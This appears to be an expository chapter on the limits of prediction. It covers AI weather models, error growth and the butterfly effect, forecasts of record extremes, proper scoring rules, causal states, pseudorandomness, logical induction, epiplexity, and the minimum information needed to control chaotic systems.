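The network with the least information, only the slow variables every six hours, made better forecasts than the network with complete records. After four and a half days, the network with complete records had about seven times as much error in the slow variables. The Lyapunov exponents, measured from the growth of tiny errors in the slow variables, help explain the difference.

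| System or network | Lyapunov exponent (per time unit) | Time for an error to double |
|---|---|---|
| The equations themselves | 21.9 | 3.8 hours |
| Network with all variables, 36-minute steps | 26.8 | 3.1 hours |
| Network with slow variables only, 36-minute steps | 3.05 | 27 hours |
| Network with slow variables only, 6-hour steps | 2.81 | 30 hours |

The network with complete records reproduces the fast variables with small errors, which double every few hours and soon spread to the slow variables. A network without fast variables avoids these errors. It still makes a small error whenever the effect of the fast variables differs from usual, but that error grows about eight times more slowly than it would under the real equations. Lengthening the step from 36 minutes to 6 hours made little further difference to the growth rate, so most of the reduction came from leaving out the fast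 variables.

The sevenfold gap may have another cause, though, because predicting 264 numbers is harder than predicting eight. At each step length, the networks that predicted all 264 already had six or seven times as much error in the slow variables after a single step as the networks that predicted eight. The growth rates are better evidence, because they don't depend on the size of the first error. Both kinds of network also only approximate the system, so the experiment doesn't show that someone with the exact equations should discard any of those equations.

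Pangu-Weather gave a similar result for the real atmosphere. It consists of four networks, with time steps of 24, 6, 3 and 1 hours. Hassanzadeh and colleagues ran each one on its own and measured how long its forecasts stayed above the usual threshold for usefulness, a correlation of 0.6. The 24-hour network lasted 9.3 days and the 1-hour network only 2.0 days.

Repetition may explain part of this drop, since the 1-hour network had taken 48 steps by the end of day two, and its designers meant it only to fill in the hours between longer steps. But the errors also grew differently. In the 24-hour network, small and large errors grew at the same rate, while in the 1-hour network smaller errors grew faster, as they do in physics-based models. Hassanzadeh and colleagues don't claim this is the real butterfly effect. The 1-hour network can behave unphysically near the poles, and its errors didn't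 always grow fastest where it was raining.

These results are surprising because physics-based models usually improve with a finer grid. The designers of those models have to write approximate formulas for the average effect of anything smaller than a grid cell, and these formulas are a major source of error. A model with a finer grid relies on them less. An AI model learns the average effect from the records, so it can avoid much of the error growth that comes with small features.

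### Predicting yesterday

Hassanzadeh and colleagues also trained networks to predict an earlier state from a later one, which they call backcasting. They used the same designs and records as for forecasting. With ERA5 and a 24-hour step, the forecasting network was useful for 9.1 days into the future, and the backcasting network for 6.5 days into the past.

The second number should be close to zero, because friction and mixing destroy the evidence of what came before. Suppose a metal rod has alternating warm and cool bands, and the temperature differences between them shrink tenfold every minute. In bands half as wide, the differences would shrink 10,000-fold every minute. Calculating the rod's past means undoing this shrinking, which magnifies measurement errors by the same factor. An error of one part in a million would swamp the wide bands six minutes back, and the narrower ones a minute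 and a half back. A real rod has patterns of every width, so the calculation fails almost immediately.

Backcasts from the network with complete records failed in the same way as the Lorenz 96 equations do when a computer runs them backwards. A network could recover the past only with the coarser records. This suggests that the coarser records have lost the small, fast processes that make the past unrecoverable.

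A network trained on coarse records can make a sensible guess about the past without reversing the physics, because the discarded details act like random changes. Suppose each day's departure from the normal temperature is half the previous day's, plus a random change. If today is 4 degrees warmer than normal, the best guess for tomorrow is 2 degrees above normal. The best guess for yesterday is also 2 degrees above normal, because a mildly warm day followed by a random warming is more likely than a rare day 8 degrees above normal. Without the random changes, yesterday must have been 8 degrees above normal, and any error in today's reading would double with each day further back.

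The records still reflect some of the physics, since the past was harder to predict than the future. The gap was largest in the tropics, where heating and storms make the atmosphere's behaviour hardest to reverse. The backcasting network is separate from the forecasting network, so its success is evidence about the data they share, and only indirectly about what the forecasting network has learned.

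### Errors that grow too slowly

A model that is accurate because its errors grow slowly will give wrong answers about how fast errors grow. In *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, Selz and Craig (2026) compared six AI models with ICON, a physics-based model. They started several runs of each model from states that differed by a thousandth of the usual uncertainty about the weather. In the most detailed ICON runs, the variance in wind between runs grew about 100,000-fold in 12 hours, mainly in rainy areas. After two days, it was doubling about once a day.

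None of the AI models reproduced this in a physically consistent way. Differences grew at the slow rate from the start in Pangu-Weather and in Aurora, which is larger and was trained on more varied data. GraphCast and three others showed some fast early growth, but it had little to do with rain and apparently came from rounding errors in the graphics processors. When Selz and Craig ran two of these models on an ordinary processor, the fast growth disappeared.

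They also reduced the starting differences between runs from 100% of the usual uncertainty to 0.1%. In ICON, the time before the runs drifted too far apart levelled off at 12 or 13 days. In Pangu-Weather and Aurora it kept lengthening, which would imply that better measurements could extend forecasts indefinitely. ICON is also only a model, and Hassanzadeh and colleagues point out that a mismatch with it doesn't prove an AI model wrong.

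Selz and Craig suspected that the AI models missed the effect because the weather records they learned from contain errors far larger than the tiny differences in the test. But Hassanzadeh and colleagues found the same fault in networks trained on simulated records, which contain no measurement errors. In Lorenz 96, the fault disappeared when they supplied the missing variables and kept the same training method, so the missing variables are the more likely cause.

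Newer models that produce ensembles have related faults. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues, 2026) tested four of them from one starting date. Three had realistic amounts of energy in large and small features, but didn't pass energy from small features to large ones the way a physics-based ensemble did.

Selz and Craig see no sign that any of this harms everyday forecasts. Real starting errors are about a thousand times larger than the ones in their main test, and AI models handle the growth of large errors well. An earlier estimate they cite suggests that the butterfly effect would start to dominate only if forecasters cut starting errors to about a tenth of today's size.

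### Record-breaking weather

A model trained on past weather may fail when conditions go beyond anything in its training data. In *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) collected every case in 2020 in which a place on land broke its 1979–2017 record for that month. They found 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records, counting each grid point and time separately. The AI models GraphCast and Fuxi predicted temperature better overall than HRES, ECMWF's main physics-based forecast. On the records, however, HRES had smaller errors at almost every forecast range. The AI models' errors also grew steadily with the margin by which a record was broken, as if their forecasts had a soft upper limit.

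But choosing cases by their outcome can make a good forecast look bad. Suppose tomorrow's high is equally likely to be 36, 38 or 40 °C, and the record is 39. The single forecast with the smallest average squared error is 38, which will be 2 degrees too low whenever the temperature breaks the record. Always predicting 40 will look perfect on record days, but two thirds of all those forecasts will be false alarms. AI models trained to minimise average error tend towards the middle value, while HRES calculates one possible course of the weather, which may be extreme.

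Zhang and colleagues knew about this problem and ran other tests that allowed for false alarms, in which HRES still did better. Zhang then helped to write a second paper that reached a more qualified conclusion. Biegert, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?*, counted both kinds of mistake for 2022. The results for heat records were:

| Model | Share of actual records it missed | Share of its predicted records that were false alarms |
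|---|---|---|
| HRES | 47% | 65% |
| GraphCast | 70% | 50% |
| Aurora | 73% | 29% |
| Pangu-Weather | 82% | 50% |

The models' ranking depends on how heavily the score penalises each kind of mistake. Biegert and colleagues found that the forecasts contained roughly the same amount of information about extremes, though Pangu-Weather's contained somewhat less. Much of the difference between the models was in how readily they predicted a record. Someone who must not miss a heatwave could therefore act when an AI forecast comes close to the record, without waiting for one that exceeds it.

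Ensembles avoid the problem of choosing one middle value, and AI ensembles do better on heat than physics-based ones. In *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) found that 39–45% of heat records in 2022 were hotter than every run in ECMWF's physics-based ensemble, compared with 9–21% for two AI ensembles. A standard statistical correction brought the physics-based figure down to 9–16%, but the AI ensembles still gave better probabilities. In *Beyond the record*, Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026) found that as they raised the threshold further above the old record, the AI advantage grew for heat but shrank for wind.

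There is now evidence that AI models can sometimes forecast beyond their training data. But good results for heat don't carry over to wind, so it makes sense to check each model on the kind of extreme that matters to the user.

### Checking a learned model

Anyone who can run a learned model can repeat Selz and Craig's test. The user starts several runs that differ by the normal measurement error, repeats this with differences a tenth, a hundredth and a thousandth as large, and notes how long each set takes to drift too far apart. If each tenfold reduction adds the same amount of time, the model has at most ordinary chaos. If the real system has fast, small-scale processes, this suggests that the model has lost them. Runs with identical starts should stay identical, and if they don't, at least part of the drift is numerical noise. A model that fails the test can still forecast well, but it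 isn't a reliable guide to whether better instruments are worth buying.

To examine rare events, the user should fix the threshold in advance and count misses and false alarms over all cases. Checking against more than one account of what happened also helps. Wessel and colleagues compared two standard reconstructions of the weather in 2022. One had 622,799 heat records and the other had 795,818, but only 317,268 were in both. When they switched from one reconstruction to the other, the AI ensembles lost much of their lead, although measurements from 5,778 weather stations supported that lead.

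Comparing levels of detail takes more work, because the user needs versions of the model with different time steps or different sets of variables. If the coarser version predicts the quantity of interest for longer, it is the better model for forecasting that quantity. If errors grow much faster in the finer version, the coarser one is probably missing a process that matters for other questions. The user also needs to compare the errors after a single step, because a badly trained network can lose accuracy quickly too. A backcasting network allows a similar check without finer data if the user already knows that the real process is hard to reverse.

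### Beyond the weather

Hassanzadeh and colleagues tested their explanation only on the atmosphere, a simplified climate model and Lorenz 96. The same advantage should appear in other systems where the fast details matter mainly through their average effect and the agent cares only about the slow quantities. But in a running computer program, one changed bit can alter everything that follows, so knowing the average of the bits would help little.

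The average effect of the missing processes also has to stay the same. Hassanzadeh and colleagues worry about this more for long-term climate projections than for weather forecasts, because a warming climate may change how those processes behave. They cite research in which simple learned models with missing variables failed to reproduce a system's response to an outside push. Similarly, if the council changes the timing of the traffic lights, a bus passenger can't work out the buses' new average speed from her old records.

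## Giving probabilities when the exact answer is out of reach

A passenger who doesn't know when her bus will come can still say how likely it is to come in the next five minutes. She may be unsure because she doesn't know exactly where the bus is, because its journey is partly random, or because she has all the information she needs but no time to work out the answer. Better instruments help only when the starting state is uncertain, a faster computer helps only when time is short, and nothing can remove real randomness.

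*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) illustrates two reasons for uncertainty with a computer that has an input wire and an output wire. Someone who knows the program may still be unsure of the output because the input depends on a coin toss she didn't see. She may also be unsure because the program computes whether the 87,653rd digit of π is even, and she hasn't done the calculation herself. She could work out the digit by thinking longer, but not how the coin landed.

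### An uncertain starting state

Suppose the state of a system is a number between 0 and 1. At each step the number doubles, and if the result is 1 or more, it loses its whole-number part. For example, 0.3 becomes 0.6 and then 0.2. Errors double at every step, so the system is chaotic. An agent measures the state as 0.300, with an instrument accurate to within 0.005, and wants to know whether the state will be above 0.5 after five steps.

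A single forecast from 0.300 gives 0.600, so the answer seems to be yes. The agent can find out how sure to be by running an ensemble of forecasts from several starting values that fit the measurement.

| Starting value | After 3 steps | After 5 steps | After 7 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.296 | 0.368 | 0.472 | 0.888 |
| 0.298 | 0.384 | 0.536 | 0.144 |
| 0.300 | 0.400 | 0.600 | 0.400 |
| 0.302 | 0.416 | 0.664 | 0.656 |
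| 0.304 | 0.432 | 0.728 | 0.912 |

Four of the five runs are above 0.5 after five steps, so the agent should give a probability of about 80% that the value will be above 0.5. (If every starting value within the instrument's error is equally likely, the exact figure is 81%.) After three steps, all the runs are below 0.5, and the agent can be certain. After seven, the runs are scattered over the whole range, and the agent can do little better than give the long-run frequency of 50%.

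An ensemble gives good probabilities only if its starting values are spread as widely as the real errors. If the agent trusted its instrument too much and started every run between 0.299 and 0.301, all would be above 0.5 after five steps. The agent would then claim to be certain of something that has a 19% chance of being false.

An agent can discover this overconfidence by checking its calibration, because some events it called certain will not have happened. But a calibrated forecast can still be useless. If frost strikes on 30% of days, a forecaster who says "30%" every day is perfectly calibrated but gives no help in deciding which days to spray.

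A good score has to reward forecasters for telling frosty days from the others, as well as for calibration. The Brier score does both by squaring each gap between probability and outcome, and lower scores are better. The table applies it to three forecasters in the earlier frost example, where warnings came on 40% of days.

| Forecaster | Probability on warning days | Probability on other days | Brier score |
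|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the long-run frequency every day | 30% | 30% | 0.21 |
| Gives the true frequencies | 60% | 10% | 0.15 |
| Exaggerates | 100% | 0% | 0.22 |

The forecaster who exaggerates has useful information, yet scores worse than the one who has none. Some simple algebra shows why honesty pays. If a forecaster believes that the probability of frost is p but says r, she expects a score of

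p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r² = p(1 − p) + (r − p)²

The forecaster can't change p(1 − p), and (r − p)² is smallest when she says what she believes. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) calls a score "strictly proper" if a forecaster gets the best expected score only by giving her true probabilities. Some reasonable-looking scores fail this test. If the score were the plain gap instead of the squared gap, a forecaster who believed in a 60% chance of frost would expect a score of 0.48 by saying so and a better score, 0.40, by claiming to be certain of frost.

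For a quantity such as tonight's lowest temperature, forecasters can use the continuous ranked probability score:

E|X − y| − ½E|X − X′|

Here y is the actual temperature, X and X′ are two independent random draws from the forecast, and E means the average. Suppose three runs predict −2, 0 and 2 °C, and the temperature falls to 1 °C. The average distance from the runs to the outcome is 1.67 degrees, and half the average distance between two draws is 0.89, so the ensemble scores 0.78. Gneiting points out that a single forecast's score is the size of its error, so forecasters can compare single forecasts directly with ensembles. A single forecast of 0 °C would score 1, which is worse. If the temperature had been exactly 0 °C, however, the single forecast would have scored 0 and the ensemble 0.44. A fair comparison therefore needs many nights.

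### Real randomness

The golden mean process is a random sequence of zeros and ones. After a one, the next symbol is equally likely to be a zero or a one. After a zero, the next symbol is always a one, so two zeros never occur together. A typical stretch is 1101110101101. The process is named after the golden ratio, about 1.618, because the number of possible sequences grows by roughly that factor with each extra symbol.

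An agent predicting this sequence needs only the latest symbol, and storing the last million would not improve its predictions. If the latest symbol is a one, the agent should give a probability of 50% to each possible next symbol. If it is a zero, the agent can be certain that a one comes next.

In 1989 the physicists James Crutchfield and Karl Young introduced a general way to decide what to remember. Their method groups together all the pasts that give the same probabilities for the future, and *Tools for network dynamics* calls each group a causal state. The golden mean process has two causal states, one for pasts that end in a one and one for those that end in a zero. *Software in the natural world* (2024) describes causal states as a coarse-graining of the past. In *Computational Mechanics*, Shalizi and Crutchfield proved that causal states are the smallest description that allows the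 best possible predictions.

The agent's memory and its remaining uncertainty are both easy to calculate. Half of all ones lead to a zero and every zero leads to a one, so two thirds of the symbols are ones. Measured in bits, where one bit is the information in a fair coin toss, the memory needed to record the last symbol averages

(2/3) log₂(3/2) + (1/3) log₂ 3 ≈ 0.92 bits

The next symbol is as uncertain as a coin toss after a one and completely certain after a zero. The average uncertainty is therefore

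(2/3) × 1 + (1/3) × 0 ≈ 0.67 bits

Without memory, the agent would know only that two thirds of the symbols are ones, which would leave 0.92 bits of uncertainty about each symbol. Remembering the last symbol removes only 0.25 bits of this. *Synchronization and Control in Intrinsic and Designed Computation* (2010) gives the same figures and notes that a predictor has to store all 0.92 bits even though only 0.25 of them concern the future. What the agent remembers often makes no difference, because a one can follow either symbol.

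If the process is truly random, no agent can get below 0.67 bits by remembering more or thinking harder.

Causal states can also summarise a very long past. In the even process, ones come in unbroken runs of even length, separated by zeros. To predict the next symbol during a run, the agent needs to know whether the run so far has an odd or even number of ones, and the run may have begun thousands of symbols ago. The agent can keep a single record of "odd" or "even" and update it at each step, instead of storing all those symbols. *Information Accessibility and Cryptic Processes* (2009) reports that the even process and the golden mean process require the same amount of memory and leave the same amount of uncertainty about each symbol.

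Many systems are harder to summarise. *Tools for network dynamics* warns that a system with many irregularly connected parts may have a very large number of causal states. The theory also accounts only for the memory an agent needs, not the time it takes to work out which causal state the system is in.

### Too little time to compute

A pseudorandom generator is a program that turns a short random seed into a much longer sequence that looks random. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes one method, which encrypts the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on with the seed as the secret key. Anyone with the seed can reproduce the whole sequence.

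Suppose the seed is 128 bits long and an agent has seen the first thousand bits of output. In principle, it could try seeds until it found one that reproduced those bits, and then predict the rest. But there are about 3.4 × 10³⁸ seeds, and a computer that tested a billion billion of them every second would need about ten trillion years to test them all.

Cryptographers require that no fast program can tell a generator's output from real coin tosses, except with a negligible advantage over guessing. A program is "fast" if it runs in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, such as its square or cube. In 1982 Andrew Yao showed that this requirement is equivalent to requiring that no fast program can predict the next bit noticeably better than guessing. To see one direction of the equivalence, suppose a program could predict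 the next bit 60% of the time. Anyone could then tell the output from coin tosses by checking how often the predictions were correct.

A fast agent without the seed should therefore give each bit a 50% chance of being 1, even though the seed determines the whole sequence. An agent watching the golden mean process couldn't rule out that the coin tosses came from a generator like this, but its forecasts would be the same either way.

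Nobody has proved that such generators exist. They require one-way functions, which are easy to calculate but hard to reverse. Modern cryptography depends on the assumption that such functions exist.

### A market in mathematical statements

An agent may have to act before it can calculate the digit of π it needs, even though the digits involve no secret seed. Ordinary probability theory doesn't allow the agent to be uncertain about that digit in the meantime. It requires that if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. If the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, that is a mathematical fact, so every statement implies it, including "1 + 1 = 2". Anyone certain that 1 + 1 = 2 would therefore have to be certain of the digit before calculating it.

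Garrabrant and colleagues propose a partial solution called logical induction. They imagine a reasoner who runs a stock market in mathematical statements. A share in a statement is worth $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. Each day the reasoner sets a price for every statement, which is the probability it gives that the statement is true. Traders then buy or sell shares at these prices, and the reasoner must accept every trade. A slow theorem prover publishes a growing list of proved statements as trading goes on.

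Suppose the reasoner keeps the price of "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents forever, and a trader buys one share a day. Once the theorem prover publishes a proof, every share is certain to be worth $1, and the trader gains 50 cents each day. Her profit grows without limit, though she could never have lost more than she spent before the proof appeared.

The general definition of exploitation uses every way of labelling statements true or false that obeys the basic logic of "and", "or" and "not" and agrees with the theorems published so far. Each labelling gives the trader's shares a value. A trader exploits the market if her net worth, across all days and all the labellings possible on each day, has a lower limit but no upper limit. A market meets the logical induction criterion if no trader with a polynomial-time strategy can exploit it.

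*Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) explains the advantage of labellings over paying out only when a proof appears. If payment required a proof, market prices would estimate whether each statement is provable. A statement that nobody can prove or disprove would be worthless, and so would its negation. With labellings, a trader can profit from such statements. Suppose A costs 20 cents, B costs 30 cents, and the theorem prover shows that at least one of them is true. Buying one share of each costs 50 cents, and the pair is worth at least $1, even if neither A nor B is provable on its own.

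Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a computer program can meet the criterion. Their program combines the traders into one fund, adding more traders each day, and gives each trader a limited budget. It then finds, by search, prices at which the fund can gain at most 50 cents on the first day, 25 on the second, 12.5 on the third and so on, or $1 in total, whatever turns out to be true. No trader can exploit the market, because if one could, the fund could too.

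Suitable prices always exist because the rules require each trader's orders to change gradually as prices change. If a trader would buy a share at 40 cents and sell it at 60, then at some price in between she would do neither. Brouwer's fixed point theorem extends this argument to many statements at once.

### What the market guarantees

Suppose a slow program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but nobody can prove this for all inputs. The theorem prover can check each input only by running the program, which takes longer and longer. But the claim for the nth input is easy to write down, and Garrabrant and colleagues prove that its price on day n approaches $1 as n grows, no matter how long the claim takes to prove. If the price kept falling below 99 cents, a trader could repeatedly buy a share, wait for the proof and collect a profit. Garrabrant and colleagues compare the reasoner to the mathematician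 G. H. Hardy, who could come to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved formulas after checking enough of the earlier ones.

When similar statements have no pattern that a fast trader could use, the reasoner's probability for each approaches the frequency with which such statements are true. For example, it will learn to give a probability of about 10% to the claim that a very distant digit of π is a 7, provided no fast method can predict these digits.

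Garrabrant and colleagues also prove that the prices are calibrated in the long run, but they guarantee that the frequency of true statements matches the price only if that frequency eventually settles down. To see why the condition is needed, suppose one distant digit of π determines whether the first statement in a list is true, another determines the next 10 statements together, another the next 100, and another the next 1,000. A reasoner who can't predict the digits should give every statement a probability of 50%. But if the last digit makes its 1,000 statements true, at least 90% of the 1,111 statements will be true, and the reasoner will look badly calibrated. If the frequency keeps swinging, Garrabrant and colleagues prove that it matches the price again and again, though it may be far off in between.

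A statement about its own price is a simple example of a prediction that affects its own outcome. Consider the statement "on day n, this statement will cost less than 80 cents". If it costs 50 cents that day, it is true, so traders should buy. If it costs 90 cents, it is false, so they should sell. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the price on day n approaches 80 cents as n grows. It gets so close that no fast trader can tell which side of 80 cents it will be on, and a price below 80 cents looks about 80% likely. After day n, anyone with enough computing power can calculate the exact price. This solution depends on the rule that orders change gradually as the price changes. If a trader could switch from buying to selling at exactly 80 cents, no price would satisfy her.

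Logical induction is far too slow to use because the program searches for prices by brute force. With only 20 statements priced in whole cents, there are about 10⁴⁰ combinations. The program also has no method for selecting which statements are worth considering.

An agent that needs one answer by Friday has no guarantee about that answer, because changing the prices on any finite number of days doesn't affect whether a market meets the criterion. Garrabrant and colleagues also prove that no program can calculate, for every provable statement, a day by which its price will be close to $1. Such a program would provide a general method for deciding which statements are provable, and no such method exists. Garrabrant and colleagues present logical induction as a theoretical ideal that might inspire practical methods.

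### How much a limited observer can learn

Standard measures of information assume that an observer has unlimited time. By Shannon's measure, a million pseudorandom bits generated from a 128-bit seed contain at most 128 bits of information, because the seed determines all of them. To an observer who has limited time and doesn't know the seed, they look like a million coin tosses.

Finzi and colleagues measure information for an observer with limited time. They consider every program P that can assign probabilities to some data X within a time limit T, and choose the one with the smallest total of

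(length of P in bits) + E[log₂ 1/P(X)]

The second term is the average number of bits needed to record the data using the program's probabilities. For the best program, Finzi and colleagues call the first term epiplexity, which measures the structure the observer can learn, and the second time-bounded entropy, which measures what still looks random.

A million symbols of the golden mean process have a time-bounded entropy of about 667,000 bits, but their epiplexity is tiny because the rule fits in a very short program. Finzi and colleagues prove that pseudorandom bits have a time-bounded entropy almost as large as the number of bits. They also prove that the epiplexity stays nearly constant however long the sequence is, so a fast observer can learn almost nothing from the bits.

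They also trained language models to predict cellular automata. Each model saw a random row of 64 cells and had to predict the row 48 steps later. For rule 15, which produces repeating patterns, the models quickly learned to predict perfectly, so time-bounded entropy and epiplexity were both low. For rule 30, the models made no progress, so the time-bounded entropy was high and the epiplexity was close to zero. (Rule 30 is also one of the 16 rules that Israeli and Goldenfeld couldn't simplify.) For rule 54, the models kept improving slowly as they learned more of the structure, which gave the highest epiplexity.

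An observer with less computing power may need to learn more. In another experiment with rule 54, some models predicted the final row directly, while others wrote out the rows in between. With little computing power, direct prediction worked better. These models probably learned to recognise moving structures and predict their collisions, and their epiplexity rose as they improved. Above a certain amount of computing power, writing out every row worked better, and the epiplexity fell sharply. Finzi and colleagues think these models had learned the short rule and were applying it step by step. They expect such sharp drops to be rare in natural data, where more computing power usually reveals more structure.

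The order of the data also matters to a limited observer, although Shannon's measure gives the same total in any order. For example, multiplying two large prime numbers is much easier than finding them from their product. In an experiment with chess games, Finzi and colleagues trained some models to predict the final position from the moves and others to predict the moves from the final position. Predicting the moves was harder and gave higher epiplexity, a measure of how much structure a model learns. After further training, the models that had predicted the moves were better at judging which side was ahead, but no better at solving chess puzzles. The structure a model learns may be irrelevant to what an agent needs to decide.

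Nobody can search every program, so Finzi and colleagues estimate epiplexity by training neural networks. Their simpler method adds up how far the network's errors during training exceed its final error. A more rigorous method, in which one network learns from another, usually gives an estimate several times smaller, though the two methods mostly rank datasets in the same order. The theory proves much less than the experiments suggest. If one-way functions exist, epiplexity can grow without limit, but the proof guarantees only very slow growth, in proportion to the logarithm of the data's length.

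Epiplexity helps explain why an agent can learn from a simulation that adds no information by Shannon's measure. *Are We Ready for AI-Driven Discovery?* (2026) points out that physicists' simulations turn structure hidden in the equations into a form that a limited observer can use. *Financial Epiplexity* (2026) gives the example of a risk model that learns about financial crises from a deterministic simulator. The model has to discover the patterns from the simulated prices. If it also had the simulator's code, it might have almost nothing left to learn from the prices.

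## Using feedback so that less prediction is needed

Forecasts become less accurate the further ahead they extend, but many agents can observe again before they next have to act. A cyclist can't predict how far her bicycle will be leaning in ten seconds, because every small lean grows into a larger one. She stays upright by noticing each lean early and steering to correct it. Such feedback can replace most of a long forecast, and for simple systems, control engineers have calculated exactly how much observation it takes.

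### Correcting an error that grows fivefold

In Heninger's simplified pinball, nobody touches the ball after launch, and each bounce multiplies an error by at least five. Suppose instead that a player wants to keep the ball on a particular path between two of the disks, and that she can look at it and nudge it sideways between bounces. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose each bounce multiplies the ball's distance from the path by exactly five.

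At first she knows only that the ball is within 1 mm of the path, so it could be anywhere in a strip 2 mm wide. If she does nothing, the strip will be 10 mm wide after one bounce and 50 mm wide after two. A camera can show her which part of the strip the ball is in, but it can send only a few bits per bounce. With two bits, it can distinguish four parts, each 0.5 mm wide. The next bounce stretches the part containing the ball to 2.5 mm. She knows where the middle of that part will end up, so she can nudge the ball to bring the middle back to the path. But the ball could still be anywhere in a strip 2.5 mm wide, 1.25 times as wide as before. After ten bounces the strip will be about nine times its original width, and eventually the ball will escape.

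Three bits distinguish eight parts of the strip, each 0.25 mm wide. A bounce stretches one part to 1.25 mm, so the strip is then 0.625 times its original width. After ten bounces it will be less than 0.02 mm wide.

The strip would stay the same width if the camera could distinguish five parts after each bounce, which takes log₂ 5, or about 2.32, bits. The camera can come close to this average by sending two bits after each of two bounces and three bits after the next. Over three bounces the error grows 125-fold, while the seven bits distinguish 128 possibilities, so the strip shrinks by about 2%.

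To predict 100 bounces from one measurement, the player would have to know the ball's starting position to within about 10⁻⁷² metres. Measuring it that precisely takes 232 more bits than locating the ball to within 2 cm. Steering the ball for 100 bounces also takes at least 232 bits, but she receives them a few at a time, so no single measurement has to be very precise.

Feedback also corrects for disturbances after the start, which no measurement of the starting position could reveal. Suppose vibrations can shift the ball by up to 1 mm at each bounce. If the ball is within C mm of the path and the camera distinguishes M parts, then after the next bounce and nudge the ball will be within (5/M)C + 1 mm. When M is greater than 5, this bound approaches 1/(1 − 5/M) mm over repeated bounces.

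| Parts the camera distinguishes | Bits per bounce | Furthest the ball can be from the path in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | no limit |
| 5 | 2.32 | no limit |
| 6 | 2.58 | 6 mm |
| 8 | 3 | 2.7 mm |
| 16 | 4 | 1.5 mm |
| 1,000 | 10 | 1.01 mm |

Beyond 16 parts, a better camera hardly helps, because even a perfect one can't show the player the next disturbance.

### The data-rate theorem

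Real disturbances may have no upper limit. In *Exact minimum number of bits to stabilize a linear system*, Kostina, Peres and colleagues (2018) proved that a controller can still keep a system stable if very large disturbances are rare enough. If the system's errors grow by a factor of a at each step, the minimum number of different messages the camera must be able to send is one more than the whole-number part of a, or six when a is 5.

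But a large disturbance will eventually knock the ball out of the strip. In Kostina and colleagues' method, the camera occasionally uses a message to report whether the ball is still inside. If it isn't, the controller stops nudging and searches rapidly widening strips until it finds the ball, then narrows them again. This keeps the average error finite, although individual errors can be large. Kostina and colleagues also report an earlier result that an average of log₂ a bits per step is enough if the number of bits can vary.

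These results belong to a family that engineers call the data-rate theorem. In a linear system, where errors grow at the same rate whatever their size, there may be several independent directions in which an error can grow or shrink. If λᵢ is the growth factor in direction i, a controller can keep the system stable only if it receives more than

Σ log₂|λᵢ| bits per step, counting only directions in which |λᵢ| is greater than 1

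For example, if errors grow fivefold in one direction, double in another and halve in a third, the threshold is 2.32 + 1 = 3.32 bits. The third direction needs no observation because its errors disappear without correction.

The theorem relates information to time in the same way as the horizon formula, in which each extra bit about the starting state extends the horizon by one doubling time. A controller needs one bit per doubling time for each direction in which errors grow, but it can keep collecting these bits for as long as it runs instead of relying only on what was known at the start.

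*Stabilizing a system with an unbounded random gain* (2018) gives a strategy that uses a finite number of bits to stabilise a system even when its growth factor at each step is unpredictable. Unreliable communication is harder to deal with. A message that arrives correctly but late is less useful to a controller, because the error has grown in the meantime. *The necessity and sufficiency of anytime capacity for stabilization* therefore uses a measure of a noisy link that accounts for delay and is stricter than the link's average rate.

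The theorem also assumes that the controller can push with any force. If the ball is 1 mm from the path, the next bounce will take it to 5 mm, so a nudge of less than 4 mm will leave it further away than before. A player with weak nudges has to correct errors while they are small, because even with a perfect camera she can't bring the ball back once it has drifted too far.

### Keeping a chaotic system within a region

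An agent may only need to keep a system within some region, such as the safe temperatures for a chemical reactor, rather than near one exact state. Errors that move the state within that region then do no harm.

Kawan (2020), in *Control of chaos with minimal information transfer*, extended the data-rate theorem to this goal for hyperbolic systems, a class of chaotic systems in which every small error splits into a growing part and a shrinking part. The controller needs at least as many bits per step as the total instability minus the instability that doesn't lead out of the region. The total is the sum of the positive Lyapunov exponents, in bits, and the amount subtracted is an entropy that measures how quickly different courses of events multiply inside the region.

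In a simplified example, a system stretches its region to five times its length at each step. Three of the resulting fifths land back on the original region, each covering it completely, and the other two land outside. The total instability is log₂ 5, or 2.32 bits, and the part that stays inside is log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits. The controller needs at least the difference, 0.74 bits per step, which is about a third of what it would need to hold the system at one point. It would need the full 2.32 bits if only one fifth landed inside, and no observations if all five did, even though the motion would still be chaotic.

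Kawan proved that the bound is exact in two extreme cases, which correspond to the last two versions of the example. Between those extremes, a controller might need more than the bound. In a linear system, similar methods solve the problems of holding the system near a point, keeping it inside a region and bringing it back from anywhere. *Invariance Properties of Controlled Stochastic Nonlinear Systems under Information Constraints* (2019) emphasises that these are fundamentally different problems in nonlinear systems. For example, a controller that can keep a ball on its path may be unable to bring it there from elsewhere.

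### Steering chaos with small pushes

A controller can sometimes wait for a chaotic system to come close to the desired state on its own. Ott, Grebogi and Yorke described the best-known method for this in *Controlling Chaos* (1990). They observed that a chaotic system typically has infinitely many unstable periodic orbits, which are repeating patterns it would follow forever if it started exactly on one. It never does, so it follows each pattern only briefly before drifting away.

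A simple example is a number that doubles at each step and drops its whole-number part. If it starts at exactly 1/3, it alternates between 1/3 and 2/3 forever. If it starts at 0.334, its distance from this pattern doubles at every step. Suppose an agent wants to keep the number in this pattern and can add or subtract up to 0.01 at each step. It waits until the number comes within 0.005 of either value, which takes about 100 steps on average. The next doubling would turn an error of 0.005 into 0.01, which the agent can cancel.

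If the agent's instrument is accurate to within 0.001, each correction may leave an error of up to 0.002. The next correction needs a push of at most 0.006, so the agent can hold the pattern forever. A forecast made with the same instrument would be useless after nine steps.

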